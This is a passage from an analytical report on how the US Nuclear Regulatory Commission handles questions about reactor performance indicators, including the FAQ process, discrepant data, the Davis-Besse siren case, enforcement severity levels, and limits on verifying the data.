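Other requests have concerned natural causes. An NRC log lists four from February and March 2008, all about the indicator for unplanned power changes. Salem asked about vegetation debris in its intake water, Diablo Canyon about material that storms washed in, Robinson about lightning, and Browns Ferry about a run of small fish called threadfin shad. Diablo Canyon had already raised the problem of kelp in 2001.

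The answers could include detailed conditions. In a proposed answer from 2008, the NRC excused a power reduction caused by an unusually severe invasion of algae. It would also excuse similar events until the plant finished improving its water screens, as long as the licensee had procedures to make them less severe. After that, such events might count. An inspector checking the plant's count later would have needed to know about the exception, the size of the original invasion and the state of the screens.

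The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2023) describes another case involving lightning, a 2023 request from Turkey Point 3 not to count a scram that occurred after a strike disturbed the power grid. A licensee can still argue that its own case differs from a published precedent, such as the ruling that scrams from the 2003 blackout counted.

### Changing the rules

A different kind of question came up in 2020 about the drill participation indicator, which counts key emergency staff who took part in a drill in the past eight quarters. Plants put off drills because of the COVID-19 pandemic, so some staff were going to pass that limit. For example, someone who last took part in May 2018 would count through March 2020 but would need another drill by the end of June.

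NRC staff and the industry agreed to revise the guideline through the FAQ process, even though nobody doubted what "eight quarters" meant. The NRC recorded the agreement after a meeting on 15 April 2020, the same day that the NRC's *FAQ 20-02* (2020) lists as its submission date. The answer took effect immediately. The industry submitted a revised version, the NRC's *FAQ 20-02 R1* (2020), in October, and late that year the two sides discussed NRC plans to extend the measure to June 2021.

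An interpretation explains what the rule already required, so a licensee that misread it has to correct its data. A rule change sets a new requirement that applies from a certain date. FAQs cover interpretations, rule changes and exceptions, so counting them does not show how often the text was unclear.

For planned changes, the NRC expects a white paper first. Anyone may write one, and it explains the problem, the proposed change, the affected lines of the guideline, and the work needed to implement the change. Approval of a white paper does not change what plants report. The industry usually has to turn it into an FAQ, and only the approved FAQ counts as guidance. In one case about drill performance, the NRC received the white paper in August 2019 and discussed its response in January 2020, but the industry did not submit the FAQ until February 2021. The process was faster for the NRC's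 *FAQ 21-01* (2021), which adapts the complicated scram rules to AP1000 reactors. The NRC approved the white paper on 18 November 2020, and the industry submitted the FAQ ten weeks later.

A new indicator or threshold has to pass more tests. The working group considers whether the indicator would be objective and open to audit, give the NRC and the licensee enough time to correct a decline, and encourage them to act appropriately. It may also try the change at a sample of plants. The NRC division director decides first whether to continue and later whether to adopt the change. If licensees would have to report different data, the White House budget office must also approve the new data collection, which could take about nine months.

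The NRC lists a steady flow of FAQs among the reasons to change an indicator. That gives some support to NEI's proposal to drop the indicator for complicated scrams, which has produced more FAQs than any other indicator since 2012.

### How many questions, and how long they take

The table groups the archive's 53 entries for Revision 8 by indicator. It lists the Nine Mile Point 1 entry under complicated scrams, although the archive's index lists it under power changes.

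| Indicator | FAQs |
|---|---|
| Complicated scrams | 11 |
| MSPI, all five systems | 11 |
| Unplanned power changes | 7 |
| Unplanned scrams | 5 |
| Reliability of warning sirens (now retired) | 5 |
| Drill performance | 4 |
| Drill participation | 3 |
| Safety system functional failures | 2 |
| Exposure control | 2 |
| Scrams and power changes together | 1 |
| Coolant leak rate | 1 |
| Security equipment | 1 |

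There are no disputes over how to count the indicators for coolant activity and releases of radioactive material. Both are defined in terms of other technical limits, which may leave less to argue about, but licensees also have few such events to report.

The number of new questions has fallen greatly. Identification numbers on the archive's older FAQs had reached 159 by 1 April 2000, the day before the ROP began, and 296 by December 2001. If the numbers run in order, the working group was then handling about 80 questions a year. The archive has nine entries with 2014 numbers and three for each year from 2021 to 2023. The NRC's *ROP Task Force Approved FAQ Log* (2025), dated July 2025, has only two, one for 2024 and one for 2025. A more complete guideline probably explains part of the decline. Plants also have fewer scrams to disagree about than they did in the early years.

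The dates of five questions show roughly how long decisions take. For Nine Mile Point 1, the table uses the date of the meeting where the question was introduced.

| Question | Event | Submitted or introduced | Answer took effect | Days to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, high radiation area | 2 June 2012 | 16 August 2012 | 13 May 2013 | 270 |
| Brunswick 1, leak | 28 March 2019 | 22 May 2019 | 31 July 2019 | 70 |
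| Nine Mile Point 1, scram | 6 September 2017 | 22 January 2020 | 24 June 2020 | 154 |
| Drill participation, COVID-19 | None | 15 April 2020 | 15 April 2020 | 0 |
| Turkey Point 4, dose rate alarm | 16 September 2023 | 26 March 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 106 |

For Nine Mile Point 1 and Turkey Point 4, more than four fifths of the time between event and answer had passed before the working group saw the question, so faster meetings would have helped little in either case. The dose rate case had waited so long that Revision 8 of the guideline had replaced Revision 7. The NRC's *FAQ 25-01* (2025) quotes Revision 7, which was in force when the licensee first reviewed the event.

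Once a question reaches the group, how quickly it is settled depends on the schedule of meetings. The Brunswick question had a tentative answer by 19 June 2019, four weeks after submission, according to NEI's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2019), but the answer did not take effect until six weeks later. The final step can be quick. The NRC's notice for a public meeting on 17 January 2019, which Govan (2019) describes in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Monthly Public Meeting*, listed the answer to a question about a shutdown of Turkey Point 3 as only proposed. The answer took effect the day of the meeting.

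No success rate for licensees is available, because the archive's index lists the plant and subject of each question but not who prevailed, and many questions had no opposing sides. Among the disputes described here, the NRC supported the licensee at Salem 2 and Nine Mile Point 1 and ruled against it at Brunswick 1 and in the 2001 turbine case, but four cases are too few to establish a tendency.

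### Precedent, delay and who takes part

The main strength of the process is that the NRC must give its reasons in public. The Brunswick answer includes Duke's full argument, the readings, a photograph of the broken coupling, and the staff's reply. Another licensee with a sudden leak can read it and see that the same argument is likely to fail. If one inspector and one plant had settled the question privately, other licensees would have had no such warning, and inspectors in different regions might have decided similar cases differently.

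An answer about one plant can also become a rule for all plants. The archive marks 26 of its 53 entries as generic, and at least seven of those began with an event at a particular plant. One arose when Susquehanna 1 was reducing power on 11 June 2013 to adjust its control rod pattern. Under the rule, as the NRC quoted it, a drop of more than 20 percent of full power beyond the planned reduction counts as an unplanned power change. If a plant plans to reduce power to 75 percent, a problem that takes it to 60 percent does not count, but one that takes it to 50 percent does. The same rule applies to every plant that plans power reductions, so a shared answer is more useful than one that applies only to Susquehanna.

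Answers are less useful as precedent when the staff limit them to a single event, as they did for Nine Mile Point 1, or when there are many exceptions. At least six of the 53 entries are requests for exceptions. The full archive is 176 pages long, and the guideline has a separate appendix for plants with special circumstances. NEI makes the answers easier to keep track of by adding approved ones to each revision of the guideline, but Revisions 7 and 8 were more than 11 years apart.

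Delay has been a complaint for almost as long as the process has existed. In the second revision of the guideline, NEI (2001) added text on the importance of acting quickly and sharing information, but delays continued. The NRC's *FAQ Log* from 2005 still includes a question about a scram at LaSalle 2 in April 2001, which the working group had introduced, discussed, put on hold and discussed again. Most indicators cover only four quarters, so a slow answer can arrive after the event has left the calculation, as at Nine Mile Point 1. A late answer still corrects the historical record and guides other plants, but it cannot trigger an inspection when one might have been useful.

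Some of the delay comes from the waiting period, which gives outsiders time to comment, but in practice they have little influence. For the COVID-19 meeting, the NRC listed NEI and two plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, as the external participants. Members of the public can speak at meetings, fill in surveys or write to the agency's public affairs office. NRC staff then decide whether a suggestion has merit and, if it does, write the white paper. A licensee, by contrast, can present its own case directly to the group.

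This imbalance matters most for rule changes and exceptions, where both parties may prefer the easier answer. When a licensee and an inspector disagree about an interpretation, one of them argues for counting the event. Nobody at the April 2020 meeting had the job of arguing that plants should find a way to hold their drills or accept a worse number. The agreed relief may well have been right, since drills would have brought emergency staff together during an epidemic, but it faced no serious opponent. The safeguard is that the NRC can refuse, as it did at Brunswick, and must publish its reasons either way.

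The process also depends on someone noticing a doubtful count. Until 2026, inspectors had to complete samples under IP 71151, which gave them a regular chance to compare their reading of the rules with the licensee's. Resident inspectors will still notice scrams and large leaks without those samples. They are less likely to come across a power change that a licensee classified as planned or a drill it scored generously, and a licensee has little reason to submit an FAQ about a count that nobody has challenged.

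## What happens when reported data are wrong or missing

Licensees resolve most errors in indicator data by correcting them in a later report, and disputes over whether there is an error can go through the FAQ process. If these steps don't resolve the problem, the NRC can declare the indicator discrepant and take control of it under IP 71150. It can also cite the licensee for violating 10 CFR 50.9.

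Early inspections of how licensees collected their data found several kinds of errors. In *Submission of the Results of the Temporary Instruction 2515/144 Inspections*, Brockman reported issues at three sites in the NRC's Region IV. Diablo Canyon and River Bend had problems with how to count a safety system's downtime while a supporting system was out of service, and South Texas Project failed to report factual data. Brockman still judged all the licensees in the review generally effective at running the indicator program.

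### When an error becomes a discrepancy

The current version of IP 71150, *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026), defines a discrepancy as a difference between what happened at the plant and what the licensee reported. The cause can be a mistake in collecting the data or a misreading of NEI 99-02. The NRC issued this version on 2 June 2026, and it took effect on 1 July.

A discrepancy is major if correcting it pushes the indicator over a threshold, because the NRC might then have to respond differently under the Action Matrix. Leaving out the fourth unplanned scram in a year is a major discrepancy because the correction turns the indicator White. If a plant that ran most of the year reported one scram when there were two, the indicator stays Green and the discrepancy is not major. The definition does not seem to cover a licensee that counts too many events and wrongly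 gets a White indicator, but that licensee has a strong incentive to correct the mistake itself.

A discrepancy is recurring if the licensee fails to resolve identified discrepancies "multiple times over a period of four quarters." The NRC does not define "multiple." This category covers licensees whose errors are too small to change an indicator's color but recur.

Before using the procedure, the NRC's regional office has to try to resolve the problem with the licensee, for example through an FAQ. It can then use the procedure only if the problem remains unresolved or suggests weaknesses in how the licensee collects or reports data. The April 2019 edition of the NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* also required the region to have lost confidence in the licensee's ability to report. Signs of a possible weakness are now enough, so the threshold appears to be lower.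 The NRC can also use the procedure for old data that no longer affect the indicator.

### The gray indicator

The NRC first sends the licensee a letter that identifies the suspected discrepancy or missing data and announces an inspection. The agency also turns the indicator gray on the plant's public page and marks it with a "D" to show that it is under review.

When reported data are wrong or missing, the NRC needs another way to find out what the indicator would have shown. Inspectors can collect the data themselves if that is practical. For unplanned scrams, the plant's records and the NRC's inspection reports may be enough. Inspectors may have to read all the relevant records instead of a sample. That is easy for a handful of scrams, but for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) it could mean going through three years of records on equipment starts, failures and downtime.

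If collecting the data is not practical, the NRC adds inspections on the same subject. The March 2001 edition of the NRC's *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* includes a model plan for a plant with no data on the unavailability of a safety system. Inspectors would check the positions of valves and switches more often, walk through the complete system, and review its outstanding maintenance requests. These inspections could reveal the kind of problem the missing number was meant to detect, although they would not reproduce the number itself.

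The NRC sets no standard number of hours for this work, which is usually done in addition to the baseline program. The effort depends on how long the data have been unreliable and what other inspections the plant is due for.

A licensee that sends no data can go straight into this process. Because reporting is voluntary, withholding data does not in itself violate 10 CFR 50.9, which covers the information a licensee does provide. But the licensee would gain little, since the NRC would send inspectors to collect the data or to inspect the plant more closely. Data can also be missing because a plant has been shut down for a long time. In 2001 the NRC noted that such a plant cannot report indicators based on critical hours, and that it may need extra inspection for a few quarters after it restarts.

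When inspectors have finished and recalculated the indicator, the NRC gives it the color that their results support. The agency nevertheless keeps control of the indicator until three conditions are met:

- The licensee has found and corrected the root causes.
- The licensee has corrected the data.
- The NRC has verified that the data can be collected and reported accurately.

It then sends a second letter to end the process.

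### When a wrong number is a violation

Inaccurate data can violate 10 CFR 50.9 whether or not the NRC uses IP 71150. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Enforcement* (2020) justifies a sanction on the ground that wrong data prevented or delayed a response by the agency. The NRC ranks such violations from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Severity Level IV.

For indicator data, the severity level depends on how the NRC would have responded to the correct data, not on the size of the error. Leaving out one scram can therefore be a Level IV violation at a plant close to the White threshold, though the same omission would not change the indicator's color at a plant further from it. The table compares the severity levels for honest errors with the levels the NRC treats as roughly equivalent to inspection findings of the same color.

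| Color that the error hid | Honest reporting error | Inspection finding of that color |
|---|---|---|
| White | Level IV | Level III |
| Yellow | Level III | Level II |
| Red | Level III | Level I |

An honest reporting error ranks below an inspection finding of the color it hid, and an error that hid a Red indicator ranks no higher than one that hid a Yellow. The NRC's reason is that the Action Matrix determines its response once the licensee corrects the data, so a plant with a Red indicator gets the stronger response anyway. This works well if someone finds the error quickly, but if that takes years, the inspection may come too late to be of much use, and the severity level does not make up for the delay.

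The ranking dates from the start of the ROP. In a paper to the commissioners, the NRC staff reported that the most significant outside comment was about the threshold for citing licensees over errors in indicator data. When the NRC revised its enforcement policy in 2000, it added an interim policy that let it be lenient about such errors while licensees learned the rules.

The NRC normally treats a Level IV violation at a reactor as "non-cited," which means it records the violation but does not issue a formal notice. The licensee loses this treatment if it is slow to return to compliance, does not enter the problem in its corrective action program, or repeats the violation because its earlier correction was inadequate.

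A licensee also loses lenient treatment if the violation was willful. Level III is the maximum severity only for honest errors, so a deliberate false report could be rated more severe. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* includes a falsification case at the Farley plant, although it did not involve indicator data. In late 2011, four contract employees skipped hourly fire patrols and logged them as done. In March 2013, the NRC cited the licensee at Level III for violating both the fire protection rule and 10 CFR 50.9.

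A revised enforcement policy took effect on 27 February 2026. The NRC (2026) lists several groups of severity examples that it changed, including those for reactor operators and fuel facilities, but does not mention indicator data. The list may be incomplete, but the ranking for indicator errors probably still applies. The agency updated its instructions to enforcement staff in July to match the new policy (NRC, *Enforcement Manual Change Notice*, 2026).

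### The sirens at Davis-Besse

The best-documented use of IP 71150 concerns the warning sirens around the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 7 May 2004, officials in Ottawa County ran their monthly test and none of the county's 49 sirens sounded. As a security measure, the sirens blocked any signal whose time differed from their own clocks by more than 90 minutes. The sheriff's equipment was still on standard time, while a technician's computer had set the sirens' clocks an hour ahead of daylight saving time. Because of this two-hour gap, the county had unknowingly been unable to sound its sirens for ten days.

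At the time, the NRC used an indicator, since retired, that measured the share of siren tests that succeeded over 12 months. Davis-Besse had only 13 regular tests a year, so one complete failure was enough to turn the indicator White.

After the failure, the licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), agreed with the county to test more often. From 1 June, FENOC staff sent the sirens a ten-second silent signal every working day. The company also revised its procedure so that these tests would count toward the indicator. In June, 21 silent tests of 54 sirens (the county's 49 and five in neighboring Lucas County) added 1,134 results to the 162 from the quarter's three regular tests.

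The NRC's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station Special Emergency Preparedness Inspection* (2005) compares the company's figures with the inspectors'. The right-hand column leaves out the silent tests and the tests of the five Lucas County sirens that did not qualify.

| 12 months ending | Reported by FENOC | Recalculated by inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2004 | 1,771 of 1,836 = 96.5% (Green) | 593 of 642 = 92.4% (White) |
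| 30 September 2004 | 5,004 of 5,076 = 98.6% (Green) | 593 of 642 = 92.4% (White) |

The silent tests raised FENOC's figure by two percentage points between June and September, while the result of the regular tests stayed the same.

NEI 99-02 required each test to use the equipment that would sound the sirens in an emergency. FENOC ran the silent tests from its own emergency center, which was not normally staffed, or from a separate computer at the sheriff's dispatch center. In an emergency, the dispatchers would have used a touch screen. FENOC had counted thousands of successes from the silent tests, but the inspectors concluded that none of those tests would have revealed the causes of the May siren failure.

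NRC staff learned of the plan in June, before FENOC had reported any of the new tests, and questioned it. The company included the tests in its July report anyway. According to FENOC's *Correction of Performance Indicator Data for the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, the NRC declared the indicator discrepant by letter on 21 October. The agency turned the indicator gray on its website and sent two inspectors to the plant for five days. FENOC corrected the data on 4 November, and its new figures matched those in the table. With the corrections, the indicator was White from the second quarter of 2004 through the second quarter of 2005.

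In January 2005 the NRC sent FENOC a "choice letter" that described the apparent violation and offered the company a conference or a chance to reply in writing. In its written reply, FENOC accepted a Level IV violation but disputed the NRC's statement that the company had had several opportunities to correct the data before submitting them. In its *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2005), the NRC conceded that it had not questioned the choice of equipment until after the July report. It maintained, however, that the guideline was clear and that its earlier questions should have led the company to the right answer.

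On 5 May 2005 the NRC decided to treat the error as a non-cited Level IV violation because it was not willful and FENOC had recorded and corrected it. The NRC issued a White finding and a formal notice of violation for the siren failure itself.

The error probably had less effect on oversight at Davis-Besse than it would have had elsewhere. The inspectors had argued that the false Green color was harmful because a White indicator would have led to a supplemental inspection under IP 95001, as it would have at most plants. But the NRC had suspended the normal ROP at Davis-Besse, and a special panel was already deciding how closely to inspect it.

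The NRC took another seven months to regain confidence in the siren data. At the agency's request, FENOC completed a separate analysis of why it had reported the wrong numbers. According to the NRC's *White Finding and Violation; Discrepant Alert and Notification System Performance Indicator Data* (2005), the company found that it had not adequately studied how other plants counted siren tests, had not used the FAQ process, and had not sufficiently reviewed its decision to count the silent tests. The NRC accepted the analysis and declared its confidence restored on 5 December 2005, more than 13 months after it had labeled the indicator discrepant.

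FENOC openly wrote the change into its procedure and defended it to the NRC, which fits the finding that the error was not willful. But it kept counting the tests for a second quarter after NRC staff had questioned them. A typing mistake that hid the same color would have the same severity ranking, as long as neither error was deliberate.

### Finding errors after June 2026

The NRC can use IP 71150 only after someone has noticed that data are wrong or missing. In the 2019 edition, the NRC expected either the licensee or its own inspectors, working under IP 71151, to find errors. In the June 2026 edition, inspectors find them under "applicable inspection procedures." According to the NRC's *Change Notice 26-023* (2026), the agency made the revision because IP 71151 was retired.

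In 2019 a plant that left the process after fixing its data went back to regular checks under IP 71151. In the revision, the NRC removed that step without replacing it, so a licensee with a recent history of wrong data faces no required check once the second letter arrives.

The Davis-Besse case does not show that yearly sampling would have caught the problem. NRC staff learned about the silent tests before the company had reported any of them. FENOC had also been wrongly counting most tests of the five Lucas County sirens since at least April 2003, when yearly checks were mandatory, but inspectors found the error only during the special inspection. They found it because they already doubted the data and were looking closely at how the tests worked.

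The NRC seems to have used IP 71150 rarely, although the evidence is thin. The NRC's *Performance Indicators Clarifying Notes*, a plant-by-plant list, mentions the procedure only for Davis-Besse. That note still describes the siren problem as unresolved, so it must date from about 2005, and the list may leave out cases closed before then or opened later. Even if Davis-Besse were the only case, that could mean that licensees report accurately, that they correct their errors before the NRC has to step in, or that nobody notices the errors that remain.

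## What verification has found

The panel that evaluated the trial run of the ROP recommended that, before the program began in April 2000, the NRC work out how to handle inaccurate indicator data (Gillespie, *Final Report of the Pilot Program Evaluation Panel*). Since then, the NRC has judged the data's accuracy mainly by counting errors large enough to change an indicator's color, and it has found very few.

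### Errors that changed a color

The NRC's *ROP Performance Metrics* (2000) defined a count of the discrepancies that inspectors found under IP 71151 and that took an indicator across a threshold. Regional offices were to report every one. The agency expected the count to be low and either stable or falling, and it planned to use the first year as a benchmark for later years.

Inspectors found two such errors in the first year, from April 2000 to March 2001, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Performance Metrics*. The licensee had missed both. A later NRC summary, *Reactor Oversight Process*, reports a total of three since 2000. In each case, a licensee had not counted hours of safety system downtime.

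Early inspections under Temporary Instruction 2515/144 reviewed how plants collected their data. At Diablo Canyon and River Bend, the problem was again the downtime indicator, which the MSPI replaced in 2006. This suggests that the main cause was a confusing definition rather than general carelessness, since careless staff would have made mistakes in the other indicators too.

The table gives the results for the years with a stated outcome.

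| Period | Errors that changed a color | Details |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 to March 2001 | 2 | Both found by inspectors |
| 2004 | 0 | The Davis-Besse siren error moved to the 2005 count |
| 2005 | At least 1 | The NRC's test for this metric failed |
| 2009 | 0 | The NRC saw an improving trend since 2006 |
| 2012 | 1 | Robinson, safety system functional failures |
| 2013 | 1 | Susquehanna 2, complicated scrams |

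The zero for 2004 depends on how the NRC dated errors. Richards (2005), in *Reactor Oversight Process Annual Self-Assessment Performance Metrics*, explains that the NRC assigned each error to the quarter when it issued the inspection report. Inspectors examined the Davis-Besse sirens in late 2004, but their report came out in 2005. The metric failed that year because of what the NRC called a recent trend in verification issues and discrepant indicators.

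By 2009 the NRC was counting indicators that it had declared discrepant under IP 71150, in addition to errors from the yearly checks. The low numbers for 2009, 2012 and 2013 are somewhat more reassuring because they cover more kinds of error than the first two figures.

The error at Robinson was corrected so late that the White result fell outside the four-quarter assessment period, according to the NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metrics* for 2012. At Susquehanna 2, the indicator should have turned White in the last quarter of 2012, but the inspection report that documented the error is dated May 2013. That was the only case in the 2013 edition of the *Metrics*, which set a fixed standard for success of fewer than three cases a year.

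The NRC staff reviewed the whole period in their February 2026 paper to the commissioners and reported that checks under IP 71151 had led to very few violations or findings. Most concerned the validation and reporting of data, and very few involved a threshold change that moved a plant in the Action Matrix. The staff gave no figures for these statements.

### Why the error rate is unknown

These counts leave out every error that was not close to a threshold, so they do not give an error rate. With 11 checks a year at a typical reactor, the country's 95 reactors needed about 1,000 even without the site-wide checks. Suppose that 5 percent of the indicators checked were wrong by one event, and that 2 percent were close enough to a threshold for one event to matter. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of color changes would be:

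**1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 a year**

A count of one a year could therefore be consistent with 50 wrong indicators, with 100 if only 1 percent were close to a threshold, or with a single wrong indicator that happened to be close to one. The count would fall as plants improved and moved away from the thresholds, even if licensees kept making just as many mistakes.

For a time the NRC had a measure that included smaller errors. In the first year, it was the number of reports in which licensees corrected data errors plus the number of questions that licensees and NRC staff raised about the guideline. The total fell during the year, apart from a jump in the fourth quarter of 2000 that the NRC attributed mainly to the guidance on safety system downtime. By 2004 the corresponding metric counted only the questions.

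The small number of violations has a similar weakness. The NRC's *Consolidated Response to the 2011 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey* (2012) includes a complaint from an NRC employee that the agency treated every reporting error as minor unless it would have pushed the plant across a threshold, and that this prevented enforcement in practice. The complaint is consistent with the agency's 2004 instruction to leave most small errors out of inspection reports.

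The NRC used samples to judge its own inspection work. In 2000 it planned an independent audit of Green inspection findings, with a sample large enough for 95 percent confidence. In 2012 its staff audited 15 inspection reports and found that 98 percent of the sampled findings met the documentation rules. The following year they examined 12 of the 22 non-Green findings and judged 11 of those 12 ratings predictable and repeatable. None of the NRC's self-assessments described here gives a comparable percentage for the data that licensees report.

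A random sample could have provided an estimate of the error rate. If inspectors had chosen 300 indicator values at random, recalculated each from complete plant records, and found no errors, the NRC could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent were wrong. Inspectors made enough checks each year to cover 300 values. However, recalculating a value from complete records takes longer than checking a sample of them, especially for the MSPI, and inspectors would have had to record every error, however small.

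The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) that oversight of plant safety had improved but needed refinements. In 2013, GAO reported on differences among the NRC's regions. According to the NRC staff, the number of Green inspection findings varied most among regions that year, and the NRC responded with guidance and training on which problems were serious enough to document. If inspectors in different regions disagreed about when to write up a minor finding, they may also have disagreed about when to write up a minor error in indicator data.

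By 2020 the NRC had reorganized its metrics. In its *Calendar Year 2020 Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Metric Overview and Report*, the agency gave a Green rating to the metric that covers the reporting and dissemination of indicator data. An earlier metric with a similar name concerned whether licensees submitted the data on time and whether the NRC posted it on time, so inaccurate data could still meet it.

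### Why so few indicators leave Green

The number of non-Green indicators fell 86 percent after 2014. Plants may have become safer, the thresholds may be too loose to separate good plants from weaker ones, or licensees may count more favorably than they used to. Any of these would produce more Green indicators, so the trend alone does not show which explanation is correct.

Measures that do not depend on the indicator reports also improved, as would be expected if plants became safer. Scrams roughly halved, and accident precursors became rarer. The NRC staff found that the yearly number of non-Green inspection findings has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. They attribute some of that drop to new thresholds for security findings, but much of it to plant modifications that reduced the risk from any given equipment failure.

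It may seem odd that non-Green indicators fell so much more than scrams. But a reactor that runs all year needs four scrams to turn White, and such clusters become rare quickly as the average falls. If scrams happen independently and at the same average rate, λ per year, at every reactor, then:

**Share of reactors with four or more = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6)**

| Average scrams per reactor per year | Share with four or more |
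|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% |

Halving the average from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the share of White reactors by about 91 percent. These averages are illustrative, and the 86 percent drop covers all the indicators, but the calculation shows that a moderate improvement in performance is enough to explain a drop of this size.

It also shows that a little undercounting could have a large effect. If plants averaged one scram a year but left out one in five, the reported average would be 0.8 and the share of White reactors would fall by half. Inspectors would probably notice missing scrams, but undercounting is harder to rule out for events that take more judgment to classify.

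Closures could account for part of the improvement. Thirteen reactors have shut down permanently since 2000, and four have started or restarted. When the NRC staff calculated findings, scrams and precursors per operating reactor, the trends were essentially the same. That corrects for the smaller number of reactors, but not for the possibility that the closed reactors had more than their share of problems.

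#### Thresholds from the 1990s

If the thresholds are too loose, indicators should be Green nearly everywhere, including at plants where inspectors find serious problems. The NRC designed the ROP to maintain the industry's safety record, not improve it, so it measures performance against the level of 1995 to 1997. For safety system functional failures, it set the original threshold at the industry average plus one standard deviation, using data from July 1995 through June 1997. If the counts had followed a normal curve, about one plant in six would have been above that threshold at the time. By late 2004, NEI had told the NRC that these failures had dropped by 53 percent since the ROP began. If so, far fewer plants would have exceeded the original threshold by then.

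The NRC staff recognized early, in the *Consolidated Response to the 2004 Reactor Oversight Process External Survey*, that the number of indicators that were consistently Green at all plants called the value of those indicators into question. The staff attributed every non-Green indicator from 2015 to 2024 to transients. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* includes one of these, the fourth unplanned scram at Salem 2, in the second quarter of 2016. The staff's category must be fairly broad, since it also has to cover the White leak indicator at Brunswick 1 in 2019. But it is hard to see how it could include poor drill results or lapses in radiation control, so the indicators for those seem to have been Green at every plant for ten years.

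Looser thresholds and safer plants can both be part of the explanation. When performance improves and a threshold stays the same, the indicator separates plants less well, even if it was designed well. To test whether an indicator is still informative, someone could check whether plants with serious inspection findings tended to have worse values within the Green band beforehand. The NRC publishes the raw data, so outsiders could try this too.

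Replacing the indicators has proved difficult. In 2010 the NRC developed a framework for evaluating possible new ones and discussed it at a public meeting. The NRC and the industry then agreed to put no more resources into the framework until someone had defined the problem they were trying to solve. Before the 2026 changes, the staff again considered a complete revision but decided it would not bring the benefits they had expected.

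#### Signs of favorable counting

There is some evidence that the indicators licensees can most easily influence have improved the most, and that events cluster just short of meeting the rules for being counted. Both patterns would be expected if licensees had learned to count in their own favor.

In its 2004 comments, an industry group called Strategic Teaming and Resource Sharing said that the indicators that improved most were those that licensees had the most control over, such as unplanned power changes and occupational radiation safety. The group took this as a sign that licensees were concentrating on what the NRC considered important. It is equally plausible that some plants postponed repairs until 72 hours had passed, which would reduce unplanned power changes just as better planning of repairs would.

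In the same survey, the Union of Concerned Scientists also accused PSEG of repeatedly reducing power at Salem 1 to just above 80 percent, and so avoiding the rule that counts changes of more than 20 percent. The NRC did not confirm the accusation in its reply, but it planned to clarify both the 20 percent rule and the 72-hour rule. An operator can have good technical reasons for stopping at 81 percent, so a single case is weak evidence of avoidance. A histogram of power reductions from all plants would be better evidence. If it showed many more reductions of 19 percent than of 21 percent, the counting rule would be the likely reason.

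Some NRC employees shared the suspicion. One claimed in the 2011 survey that licensees changed their risk models when the MSPI was close to White, and that Fort Calhoun and Wolf Creek had delayed FAQs until older events dropped out of the calculation. The NRC staff replied that the agency acts on late corrections and incorrect reporting. They asked for specific examples of harm to maintenance and referred anyone with evidence of wrongdoing to the allegations program. These are one person's claims, but the yearly checks were poorly suited to testing them because inspectors did not inspect the risk models.

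The recent pattern of non-Green indicators also does not show whether plants count events in their own favor. Only one group of events still turns indicators White, and it includes scrams and large leaks, which are difficult to hide or reclassify. This pattern would appear if plants counted all other events favorably, but it would also appear if the thresholds for those events were too loose.

Scrams and precursors fell along with the indicators, so the best supported of the three explanations is that plants became safer. Loose thresholds probably explain why many indicators never change color. Favorable counting may have added to the trend in areas such as power changes, but nobody can estimate how much without data on the events that plants decided not to count.

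### Accurate numbers that miss the hazard

Inspectors under IP 71151 checked the accuracy of the indicators, meaning whether the reported numbers matched what happened under the counting rules. They did not check validity, which is whether the numbers reflect the safety of the plant. Even a perfect verification record would therefore not show that the indicators could identify an unsafe plant.

Davis-Besse's sirens were a far less serious problem than the football-sized hole that workers discovered there in early March 2002. The hole was in the head of the reactor vessel, the steel lid on the vessel that holds the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) reports that the reactor stayed shut for two years while the owner replaced the head and corrected numerous other safety problems. The NRC estimated that the plant had come closer to a meltdown than any other U.S. plant since the Three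 Mile Island accident in 1979.

The next month, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its assessment of the previous year, which ranked Davis-Besse among the top plants. This implies that the indicators had given no warning, since a White indicator would normally have kept a plant out of the best category. No indicator measures the condition of the steel in the vessel head. The closest is the coolant leak rate, which does not measure corrosion. An inspector could therefore have confirmed that every reported number was correct without learning about the hole.

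The missed warning was also a failure of inspection. The Union of Concerned Scientists considers Davis-Besse the ROP's worst performance and Palo Verde its best, where the system gave increasing warnings until the owner reversed a decline in safety. Both judgments cover indicators and inspections together, so they do not show how well the indicators work alone.

The NRC's view of what the indicators should achieve has varied. In response to the 2004 survey, the staff concluded that the program had not helped identify poorly performing plants early "to the degree envisioned." The NRC repeated this conclusion in its self-assessment for 2005. In 2012, the staff answered similar criticism by saying that the ROP was never meant to predict performance, only to respond to performance that plants had already demonstrated. By that standard, an indicator that turns White after four scrams has worked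 as intended. But a regulator that inspects less where indicators are Green still assumes that recent performance is a reasonable guide to the near future.

NRC employees were divided on the question. The agency surveyed them every two years from 2004 to 2012 and published the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators provide useful information on areas that matter for risk | 67% | 71% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
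| Indicators give an objective indication of declining safety | 45% | 58% | 61% | 71% | 65% |
| Indicators help identify plants that stand out from the rest | Not asked | 61% | 65% | 73% | 69% |

The NRC changed the wording of the last two questions in 2008, so the earlier figures are not strictly comparable with later ones. Confidence rose until 2010 and then slipped. In 2012, many respondents wrote that the thresholds were too lenient and that licensees could manage the indicators, making them less useful for revealing a decline. About two thirds of respondents still agreed with each survey statement. The survey measures staff opinion, but many respondents had seen the plants firsthand.

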